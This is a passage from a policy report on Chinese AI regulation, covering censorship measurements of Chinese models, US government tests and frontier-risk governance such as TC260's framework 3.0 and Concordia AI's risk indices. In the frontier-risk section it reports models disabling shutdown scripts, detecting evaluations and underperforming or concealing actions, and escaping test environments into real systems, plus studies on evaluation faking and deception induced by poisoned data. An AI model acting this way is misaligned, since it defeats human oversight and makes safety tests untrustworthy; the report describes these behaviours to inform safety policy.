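Only 12 topics produced an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, about 11 percent, the reasoning contained keywords from the question but the final answer contained none. The training data must have included these subjects, since R1 had just written about them. Either R1 was trained to leave them out of its answers, or something in the service intervened between the reasoning and the answer. Testing the company's interface alone cannot show which happened.

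The measure is crude, because an answer can discuss a topic without repeating its keywords. Qiu and colleagues found no such omissions for 20 harmless topics, but with so few topics that would happen about one time in ten even if the true rate were also 11 percent. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the share of keywords from the reasoning that also appeared in the answer differed significantly between the two groups. The harmless topics had nothing to do with China, so the comparison cannot show whether the omissions are specific to politically sensitive questions or also occur for questions about China in general.

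In a second test, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and asked it to write the answer. R1's own answers often lacked words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government" that appeared in V3's. V3's answers are an imperfect guide to what R1 would have written without restrictions, because V3 has its own style and comes from the same company.

The results of Qiu and colleagues are hard to reconcile with those of Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's censored answers came without any reasoning. The teams used different questions, languages and definitions, and probably found two separate behaviours. Both studies describe R1 as it was in early 2025.

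### Official framing

A fluent, detailed answer can also be slanted. China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, warned testers not to look only for forbidden subjects, because the Party's "guidance" of public opinion also works by emphasising preferred facts and interpretations. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek answered a question about atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha with vague references to international concern. The model added, unprompted, that China has consistently supported peace and dialogue.

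In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured framing separately from refusal. They collected 21,708 answers in English and Simplified Chinese from seven Chinese and two non-Chinese open-weight models that can read images. Two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged every answer. On a sample of 200, the judges agreed with the majority of three human experts about 89 percent of the time.

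Official framing was most common when the question named a person or event without showing a picture, appearing in 36.5 percent of answers. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing, so a model that used it in 10 percent of its English answers would use it in about 25 percent of its Chinese ones. The Chinese models used official framing 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the others, depending on the judge.

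Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals became rarer and official framing became more common. Counting only refusals would make it look as if Qwen had become more open. Users also lose a warning sign, since they can at least see from a refusal that something is missing. But the newest model, Qwen3.5, is larger than the first and has a different architecture, so policy may not be the only reason for the change. Yang and colleagues also tested only small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and turned off reasoning where a model had it.

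In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries about political figures. Models typically either refused to answer or left information out, and rarely did both. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are complete.

### Tests by the US government

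The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, measures how often a model agrees with talking points of the Chinese Communist Party. In September 2025, CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one dataset, CAISI found such narratives in 5 percent of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese answers.

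CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, with a larger set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Because the questions changed, these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones, so the higher Chinese figure doesn't mean that Kimi was more restricted than DeepSeek V3.1. On the new questions, Kimi scored about the same in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

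CAISI has an interest in the outcome. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its duties include looking for "malign foreign influence". When it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This is a reason to be careful with the parts that depend on CAISI's judgement, such as which statements count as misleading and which results go in the headline. It doesn't make the measurements wrong, and independent studies find the same gap between languages.

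CAISI's reports on two newer models give no results for political content. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capabilities and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and safeguards. CAISI ran the downloaded GLM-5.2 weights on its own servers and warned that the developer's service might behave differently. The ASPI results for an earlier GLM model show how large that difference can be.

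ASPI also has interests, because the Australian government set it up to advise on defence and strategy, and the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the report. Ryan and colleagues published their images and the models' responses, so others can check the work.

### Regulation, training text or caution

Chinese regulation is an obvious explanation for the results. Pan and Xu tested it with 30 of their 145 questions, which covered less sensitive subjects that people can discuss openly in China. If Chinese models were just weaker or their users wanted different things, the models should also have refused these questions unusually often. But the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on these questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Interim Measures took effect, had by far the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models. However,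 it is only one model, and its academic origins may also explain its openness.

There is also direct evidence that regulators influence both the models' training data and their filters. Pan and Xu cite the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, during which Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive content.

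A second explanation is the Chinese text that models learn from. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared language tools trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopaedia, with tools trained on Chinese Wikipedia. In one headline, Taiwan's then president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The tool trained on Baidu Baike classified the headline as negative, while the human readers and the tool trained on Wikipedia classified it as positive.

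Such text also reaches developers abroad. According to Fortune (2026), researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset, for a *Nature* paper on how Chinese propaganda gets into training data. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model it evaluated. Yang and colleagues found that asking in Chinese increased official framing by about the same factor in Chinese and non-Chinese models. Chinese rules on output can hardly explain that increase in a model from Meta.

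Something similar seems to happen in Russian. In an audit cited by StopFake, DeepSeek answered seven questions about the war in Ukraine. Its English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several Russian ones endorsed Kremlin talking points. No Chinese standard requires such endorsements, and Russian-language training text is a plausible source of them.

But training text does not explain everything. Pan and Xu found that switching from English to Chinese changed a model's refusal rate by much less than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. ASPI also found that Qwen refused more often in Traditional Chinese. A model that merely imitated its training text should be more open in that script, because much of the text in it comes from Taiwan and Hong Kong, where writers have had more freedom than on the mainland.

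The third explanation is that cautious developers restrict more than anyone requires. As a control, Ryan and colleagues showed Qwen photographs of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter demonstrations. Alibaba's service refused 15 percent of them, while Qwen on the US host answered them all. A filter that reacts to any protest is simpler to build than one that recognises which protests matter to the Chinese government. But caution is hard to separate from regulation, because vague rules and the threat of suspension give companies a reason to be careful.

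American developers are also cautious, so their models are not a neutral baseline for judging Chinese ones. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises research in which leading American models often refused to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticised democratic ones. In *InfoOps Bench*, Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 percent of requests critical of China but only 70 percent of benign political requests. If American models also leave material out, comparing Chinese models with them understates how much the Chinese models omit.

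Regulation and caution probably best explain refusals and blocked requests, which vary with the model's origin and the host. Official framing depends on language at least as much as on origin, so the training text probably contributes a good deal. The two causes overlap because the Chinese state has shaped what people can publish online and therefore what models learn.

### Comparison with the standard's targets

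In Pan and Xu's tests, Chinese models seem to far exceed the standard's 5 percent limit on unnecessary refusals. But most of the test questions concern subjects that the authorities censor, and it is unclear how many of those questions a Chinese assessor would want a model to answer.

The figures also don't fit the 95 percent target for questions that a model should refuse. Even if all of DeepSeek's refusals were on the 115 more sensitive questions, it would have refused only about 45 percent of them. On the same assumption, Baichuan would have refused 76 percent. Either the models would fail the standard's refusal test, or most of these questions don't belong in it. The second seems more likely, because asking who a dissident is isn't obviously extreme.

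Chinese testers may define violations differently. Ryan and colleagues describe a test set that Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute released for the standard in 2024. It lists a question about planning a peaceful demonstration and one about legally criticising government policy as violations of socialist values.

Refusals of plainly harmless questions are easier to judge. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five finance questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, apparently because the company's annual report quotes a speech by Xi. The 20 questions that Moonshot's interface rejected were also about finance. These strange mistakes are well within a 5 percent limit, since the benchmark made almost 3,000 attempts per Chinese model on average. Pan and Xu mention that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly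 because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

Alibaba's service refused 15 percent of the foreign protest photographs, three times the 5 percent limit. But the limit applies to the model, and Qwen refused none of the photographs when run by the US host. A model can therefore stay within the limit while people who use it through the company's service get far more refusals.

Over four generations, Qwen models shifted from refusals to official framing, which helps them do well on the standard's refusal test. This doesn't prove the test caused the change, since users everywhere dislike refusals and a company would want fewer of them anyway.

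## Measuring frontier risks

Frontier risks are very severe harms that the most capable models might cause, either because someone misuses them or because people lose control of them. For example, a model could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen or break into a power company's network. Tests of refusals and official framing show how a model handles sensitive subjects, but they don't measure these risks. Chinese officials have paid growing attention to frontier risks since 2024, but none of the rules on generative AI requires developers to measure them. Most measurements come from a consultancy, a laboratory in Shanghai and a few companies.

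### What a frontier test can measure

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers give the model a hard problem, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, let it try several times and compare its score with human experts' scores. A model that refuses may still have the ability, so a careful tester uses a version without safety training or first removes the refusals by fine-tuning.

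A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections work. Testers ask for harmful help, both directly and with jailbreaks, and count how often the model complies.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do without being asked. Testers give the model an ordinary task and leave a way to cheat, such as an unprotected file with the answers, then record whether the model cheats.

A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. A model that can answer only school-level biology questions poses little danger, even if it complies with every request. A model with expert-level abilities that never helps a terrorist might still hide its mistakes from the programmer using it.

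The 90 percent test in GB/T 45654-2025 measures little beyond one part of the safeguards, which is how often the raw model gives acceptable answers to plain questions, without jailbreaks. The 31 risks include terrorism and harm to health, so a provider could add questions about weapons to its question bank, but nothing requires it to. The pass mark is also far too low for frontier risks, since a model that answered one in ten requests for instructions on growing a pathogen would be a serious danger.

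The test reveals even less about capability, because a model that cannot design a weapon gets the same score as one that can but refuses. It also reveals little about propensity, because a model that only answers questions has no tools or task, and so has little opportunity to do anything unasked.

A model may also behave better because it has noticed that it is being tested. *Evaluation Faking*, a Fudan University study summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, put models in situations that hinted at an evaluation, some more openly than others. The researchers read the models' written reasoning for signs that the models had noticed the evaluation. More capable models were more prone to adjust their behaviour to appear safer, so tests may become less reliable as models become more dangerous.

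### From a dropped clause to Framework 3.0

The warning about long-term dangers that the draft national standard dropped in May 2024 had little practical force. It was in the general provisions of TC260-003, whose assessment chapter had tests for training data, answers and refusals but none for dangerous abilities. Concordia AI confirms that the final standard did not restore the warning.

Frontier risks soon reappeared in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published on 9 September 2024 as guidance, not law. The talk *AI Policy in China* describes the framework's coverage of these risks as extensive and points to a passage on AI becoming uncontrollable. But in a May 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Carnegie Endowment researcher Matt Sheehan calls the same version very general and light on such topics.

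According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, version 1.0 of the framework mentioned access to knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons, and AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. But Geopolitechs compares that version to a declaration, with goals and principles rather than instructions.

Version 2.0, dated 15 September 2025, was closer to a manual. It added technical measures such as kill switches, and more than 30 pieces of advice for the stages of a system's life, such as keeping the ability to return to an earlier version of a model. It introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the level depends on where and how widely people use the AI, and how intelligent it is.

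Sheehan asked people involved in version 2.0 what the greater attention to misuse and loss of control meant. They told him the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought of it. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of very advanced AI but made this a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

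TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, again under the guidance of the CAC. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads. The dangers it attributes to the models themselves include seizing permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding their real abilities and refusing instructions.

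A box in the framework gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models detected that they were in a test and then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- Some models exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, got past its barriers and broke into real systems outside.

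TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests harder to trust. This is a problem for China because its filing system depends on testing. If a model can deliberately underperform in a hacking test, it can presumably also behave better than usual when its answers are being tested. The standard's test procedure does not check for this.

The framework's principles include studying shared rules for catastrophic risks and keeping AI under human control at all times. To achieve this, TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. The framework gives countermeasures for three classes of risk: those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and wider effects on society, which include loss of human control. It also promotes regulatory "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies can try new technology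 with some tolerance for mistakes. It has separate guidance for developers, application builders, operators and users, and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools.

Version 3.0 keeps version 2.0's three factors for grading risks (setting, scale of use and level of intelligence) and adds an appendix on the principles of grading. Higher grades call for stricter measures. The factors suit a medical chatbot or a self-driving bus, where the setting and the number of users largely determine the harm, but they are less suited to frontier risks. The model in TC260's own example, which broke out of a test environment, may have had no public users. Its grade would then have to depend almost entirely on its level of intelligence, and a capability test is the obvious way to measure that.

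Like the earlier versions, all of this is guidance, and developers can ignore it without breaking the law. In his CCTV News interview, Wen Yuheng links the new emphasis on agents to models' shift since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

TC260 is also preparing standards for agents, which could eventually make some of the guidance testable. In 2026 it published a report proposing eight standards, six of them as priorities for the next one to two years. According to AI Safety in China, the subjects include safety testing for agents. The report mostly concerns everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also mentions limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. By contrast, AI Safety in China found no explicit provisions on frontier risks in TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025.

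The CAC has moved in the same direction. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that by 10 September 2026, a few days before version 3.0 came out, the CAC had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. The biology warning is the more surprising of the two. In the ChinaTalk interview, Sheehan suggested that Chinese officials worry less than American ones about terrorists with bioweapons because they do not see their country as a main target of foreign terrorist groups. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China, disagreed. He argued that the Party plans for the worst more than any other government he can think of, and that its relative lack of concern came from assumptions about what AI adds to existing dangers. Those assumptions, he said, might be changing. The CAC's warning fits Gewirtz's explanation better, though one warning is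 not much evidence.

### Concordia AI's risk indices

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks frontier risks across companies and over time. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of the platform's first report, covers the third quarter of 2025, when the platform monitored models from 15 developers worldwide for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

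The method has three steps:

1. Concordia AI runs published tests, called benchmarks, on each model.
2. It combines the results into a Capability Score, for what the model can do, and a Safety Score, for how well it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or stays honest.
3. It combines both scores into a Risk Index for each area. High capability raises the index and good safety lowers it.

A simplified formula shows how such an index behaves. Suppose that the index equals the Capability Score times the missing share of safety, *C* × (1 − *S*/100). This is not Concordia AI's own formula, and the models are invented:

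| Model | Capability *C* | Safety *S* | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 85 | 90 | 8.5 |
| C | 80 | 45 | 44 |

Model B is the most capable but has the lowest index, because it refuses most harmful requests. In the real results, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models likewise had consistently low indices in all four areas, although they were among the most capable. A low index can therefore mean either that a model has few dangerous abilities or that it has dangerous abilities behind good safeguards. In the second case, removing the safeguards would make the model much more dangerous.

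Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. In the example, models B and C are on the frontier, but A is not, because C is more capable and less safe. By this definition the most capable model is always on the frontier, however good its safeguards are, so being on it does not necessarily reflect badly on a model. Most models on the actual frontier were reasoning models, which scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

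The first report found these results on individual benchmarks:

| What the benchmark tests | Kind of test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Capability | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| Exploiting software flaws | Capability | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Hacking exercises (CyBench) | Capability | Best score rose from 25 to 40 |
| Finding errors in biology protocols | Capability | Four models beat human experts |
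| Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Capability | Best model scored 71.5, human experts 79 |
| Harmful biology requests (SOSBench) | Safeguards | 15% of models refused over 80% of requests, and 35% refused under 20% |
| Harmful chemistry requests (SOSBench) | Safeguards | 30% of models refused over 80% of requests, and 25% refused under 40% |
| 31 jailbreak methods | Safeguards | 40% of models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60 |
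| Honesty (MASK) | Propensity | Four models scored above 80, and 30% of models scored below 50 |

The biology results are the most worrying, because several models had reached expert level on some tasks while most had poor safeguards. On another set of harmful biology questions, 40 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the time, while 15 percent of models did on SOSBench. Whether a model's safeguards look adequate can therefore depend on the test questions, which the Chinese standard lets the provider choose.

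Some capability tests also leave little room to measure further progress because models already score close to the maximum. One model scored 91.7 out of 100 on exploiting software flaws. Multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's knowledge if the answers are easy to guess, as they were in the biology tests used to study filtering.

Over the year to the first report, the highest Risk Index recorded so far, which Concordia AI calls the cumulative maximum, rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. This figure can never fall, and a single reckless release can raise it even if every other developer improves. It is a reasonable measure of the riskiest available model, which is the one a criminal would choose, but not of the industry as a whole.

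Risk trends differed among Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models showed early spikes in risk in the three misuse areas, followed by declines, while biology risk rose steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan models. Grok, from the American company xAI, had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk.

The loss-of-control figures are the hardest to interpret. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That is plausible, but a model's honesty in conversation may not predict whether it would resist a shutdown or break rules to finish a task.

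Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety related to loss of control was stagnating. This difference makes sense because developers can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens with the same methods they use for political questions, but cheating on a task isn't a topic that a model can be trained to refuse.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In an update on 12 August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The increases in the first report were much smaller, at 17 to 50 percent. However, if the benchmarks or weights changed with the new version, the old and new figures are not on the same scale. The risk has probably increased because the models are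 becoming more capable, but the size of the increase is less certain.

### Red lines and yellow lines

An index can show that a risk is rising but not when a developer should stop. For that, someone has to set thresholds in advance. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, did this with Concordia AI in a risk framework published in 2025. It covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks
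- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that AI carries out without human control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between systems

Each area has a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable level of risk. The lines divide the results into three zones:

| Zone | Position | What the developer should do |
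| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy routinely and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

The yellow line is meant to give developers time to react before a model reaches the limit. If the line were 20 points below the limit and a model's ability grew by 10 points a year, the developer would have two years to react. If progress were twice as fast, the developer would have one year. A fixed distance between the yellow line and the limit therefore gives less protection when AI develops faster.

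When the laboratory first applied the framework, every recent model it tested was in the green or yellow zone, and none had crossed a red line. This result depends on how well the tests measure a model's abilities. A model that hides them, as in TC260's examples, may appear to be in the green zone when it belongs in the yellow one.

The laboratory's later tests added 17 complex cyberattack scenarios and examined how deception can spread through training. When only 1 to 5 percent of the training data was contaminated, models became dishonest in unrelated subjects too. The Chinese filtering thresholds allow a similar share of the training data, 2 to 4 percent, to be bad. The comparison is loose, because "bad" in the standard means illegal or unhealthy rather than deceptive, but it suggests that a small share of bad data can have a large effect.

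These thresholds are voluntary. They may still influence future standards, because the laboratory's head, Zhou Bowen, leads a new working group on technical standards for AI safety, according to Sheehan.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by the China-based World Internet Conference, also says developers should set capability thresholds in advance. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also says developers should keep the option of taking over from the model, reducing its functions, returning to an earlier version or shutting it down. Experts from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed, along with Chinese and foreign researchers, but the report does not bind their organisations.

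### The ministry's benchmark and the companies' own tests

Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that on 13 July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark. The benchmark is to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It is the most official of the new tests, but it does not seem to measure frontier capabilities. Its methods include automated stress tests with human oversight, and it is meant to curb jailbreaks, false statements and data leaks.

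The centre plans to test for 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025 has the same number of risks and categories, so the benchmark probably uses its list. If so, the benchmark could make the existing test harder by adding jailbreaks and a standardised platform, and providers would no longer be judged only on questions they wrote themselves. But the six dimensions do not include a model's ability to design a pathogen or attack a network, or its behaviour when it works on its own.

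Frontier testing is therefore left to the companies. Sheehan considers the Chinese companies' work on it "nowhere near the level" of their American competitors'. He thinks Chinese companies do not add voluntary checks because they already have so many compulsory ones, whereas American companies had few obligations and put their effort into voluntary tests. If he is right, the content rules may have unintentionally reduced testing for dangerous abilities by occupying staff with writing thousands of questions about the 31 risks. Differences in money and computing power could also explain the gap, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each factor matters.

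Outside grades give some support to Sheehan's view. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had seven reviewers grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. Neither did xAI or the French company Mistral, so not responding is not unique to Chinese companies. The grades depend largely on public information, so a company gets no credit for tests it does not disclose. Across the industry, companies scored lowest on preventing existential harm.

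The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, with sharing more about how it assesses risks, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. But the reviewers found that companies' evaluations were generally too narrow and that outside reviews were far from independent.

Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* headlined in early 2025. By October 2026 ByteDance had a new safety department, and DeepSeek was working to prevent reward hacking by its agents. These are useful steps, but each company decides what to test, what to publish and what result would make it delay a product.

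Independent tests can reveal risks that voluntary tests leave out. The state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority also tested AI coding models, and Concordia AI reports that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A model with this weakness could still pass the standard's test, since none of its 31 risks covers hacking.

### Testing before the weights are public

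Every test matters more when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because it cannot recall them later. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can block the users who exploit it, retrain the model or turn it off. A downloaded copy keeps working on someone else's computer, and none of the four options that the World Internet Conference wants developers to keep works for it.

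TC260 has acknowledged this problem since at least version 2.0, which warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered the warning a significant development but called the countermeasure unsatisfying, because TC260 recommended only better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

Legal scholars Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin defend open-weight models, pointing out that they spread the benefits of AI, allow a large community to audit them and report misuse, and make China less dependent on foreign technology. In a May 2025 essay summarised by Concordia AI, they propose exempting developers of open models from some liability and from duties such as registration, but only if the developers make no money from the model, disclose their data sources, publish a risk assessment, prevent misuse and fix flaws that users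 report.

Some of these conditions are practical. A company can publish a risk assessment before it releases the weights, which is more than Chinese rules now require. Preventing misuse after release is much harder, and Concordia AI doubts that monitoring users or repairing released models is currently possible.

Assessments of open and closed models should also differ. In the simplified formula above, model B had a capability of 85, a safety score of 90 and an index of 8.5. If its developer published the weights and someone trained the refusals away, its safety score would fall towards zero and its index would rise towards 85. An assessment of an open model should therefore measure the capability of a version from which the developer has removed the safeguards. Refusal rates are of little use for this purpose, and the assessment should give no credit for a filter in the developer's service.

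Concordia AI found that open and closed models were broadly similar in capability and safety in 2025, although the best models were mostly closed. The comparison covers models as their developers released them and doesn't account for how easily users can modify open ones.

If the test finds a dangerous ability, the developer can try to train it out of the finished model, but this often fails. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a study from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon University that Concordia AI summarises, found that many methods to make a model "forget" only suppress the knowledge, which returns after minimal retraining. Removing the material before training works better, at least for biology. Moonshot's cuts to the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro had a smaller effect on hacking than on biology.

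A developer can also compare its model with those already available and argue that releasing one more adds little danger. This argument is fair for a single release but fails as a rule for repeated releases. If each new open model is five points more capable than the last, each increase looks small, but ten releases raise capability by 50 points. A fixed threshold like the Shanghai laboratory's red line avoids this problem. However, the laboratory's yellow zone requires controlled deployment, which is impossible once anyone can download the model. For open weights, the yellow line would in practice have to be the limit.

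Staged release is a compromise between keeping a model closed and publishing it at once. The developer typically first gives access to a small group or offers the model only through its own service, then widens access later. During the first stage, the developer can observe how people misuse the model and still change or withdraw it. Z.ai used a staged release for GLM-5.3. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported this as a notable development before talks between China and the United States.

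A delay is useful only if the developer looks for problems during it and is prepared to keep the weights private if it finds a serious one. It helps to decide in advance what result would stop the release, because a company that has already announced a date will find reasons to keep to it. The first stage can also miss some problems, since users of the company's service cannot fine-tune the model freely or remove its filters, as they could with the weights.

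Testing cannot eliminate errors. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability nine times out of ten, and developers run it on ten models that have such an ability. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A later test could correct the mistake if the model is closed, but once an open model is released, the ability stays in circulation permanently. After the release, people may also find better tools or training methods and get more out of the model than any tester could have measured beforehand.

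These arguments favour a strict capability test before developers release the most capable open models, rather than a ban on open weights, since most models are far from any red line. China has so far required neither. The government proposed export controls on AI technology in October 2026, but Concordia AI does not expect them to end open-weight releases. Other countries have gaps too. The World Internet Conference assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for frontier risks and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for the indicator that includes governing open-source AI.

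As of December 2026, the Chinese measures and their legal status are as follows:

| Measure | Status | What it covers of frontier risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filing of public services that can influence opinion | Required | No separate frontier test |
| Tests of answers and refusals in GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but in practice needed for filing | Part of the safeguards, with plain questions |
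| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Deception of evaluators, hidden abilities, escape from test environments, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| TC260's emergency guidelines | Guidance | Nothing explicit |
| TC260's standards for testing agents | Proposed | Mainly operational failures, with some limits on autonomy |
| Industry ministry's benchmark | In development | Jailbreaks, but no dimension for dangerous capabilities |
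| Red and yellow lines of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Voluntary | Seven areas, with thresholds for action |
| Concordia AI's monitoring platform | Independent, with no legal force | Capability and safety in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control |
| Companies' own frontier tests and staged releases | Voluntary | Whatever the company chooses |
| Capability test before publishing open weights | Not required | None, unless the developer runs one voluntarily |

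## How content control and frontier safety fit together

The CAC, which regulates online content, also guides Chinese policy on frontier risks. Xinhua names the CAC's data and technology centre and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies among the bodies that worked on version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. People disagree about whether this overlap helps or hinders frontier safety. The origin of the 31 risks, most of which are older than generative AI, is part of the answer.

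### The older rules on online content

China had a list of forbidden online content by 2000. Article 15 of that year's rules, translated in China Daily's *Administration of Internet Information Services Procedures*, bars internet companies from spreading content that opposes the constitution's fundamental principles or compromises state security. Companies must also keep certain records for 60 days and give them to the authorities on request.

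A longer list followed in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), in force since March 2020. It has 11 types of illegal information, which nobody may publish, and 9 types of unhealthy information, which publishers and platforms must "prevent and resist". A further seven types are encouraged, starting with material that promotes Xi Jinping Thought. Most of the illegal types reappear among the 31 risks:

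| 2020 Provisions | GB/T 45654-2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Subversion, threats to national security, damage to national unity | Three risks in A.1 |
| Harm to the state's honour or interests | A.1, harm to the national interest or image |
| Terrorism and extremism | A.1, the same |
| Ethnic hatred or discrimination | A.1, ethnic hatred; A.2, ethnic discrimination |
| Rumours that disturb the economic and social order | A.1, false and harmful information |
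| Obscenity, violence, gambling, incitement to crime | A.1, violence, obscenity and pornography |
| Insult, slander, breach of privacy | A.4, reputation, honour and privacy |
| Regional discrimination (unhealthy) | A.2, the same |
| Insults to heroes and martyrs; cults and superstition | No separate entry |
| Clickbait, gossip, vulgarity, improper comments on disasters (unhealthy) | No separate entry |
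| No separate entry | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition, useless answers in sensitive services |

All eight risks in group A.1, on socialist core values, have a predecessor among the 11 illegal types. The Provisions also require platforms to have trained staff in proportion to their size and a channel for complaints, and the standard sets much the same requirements for AI providers. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* calls the "primary responsibility" of platforms a basic principle of Chinese platform governance. The standard applies this principle by leaving most of the testing to the provider.

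TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) at first made the link explicit by defining "illegal and unhealthy information" as the 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types in the Provisions. The draft already contained the 31 risks, but used them for the final check of the data and for the model's answers. A provider therefore had to judge a data source by one list and the filtered data by another. According to Bit Wise, the technical document of February 2024 kept both lists, but the draft national standard of May 2024 removed the reference to the Provisions.

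In the State Administration for Market Regulation's final text, the term "refers mainly" to the first 29 of the standard's own 31 risks. This changes what counts towards the 5 percent limit for a data source. A pirated novel, which has no specific entry in the Provisions, now counts. A page of celebrity gossip used to count and probably no longer does, though the word "mainly" leaves some room to count the older types.

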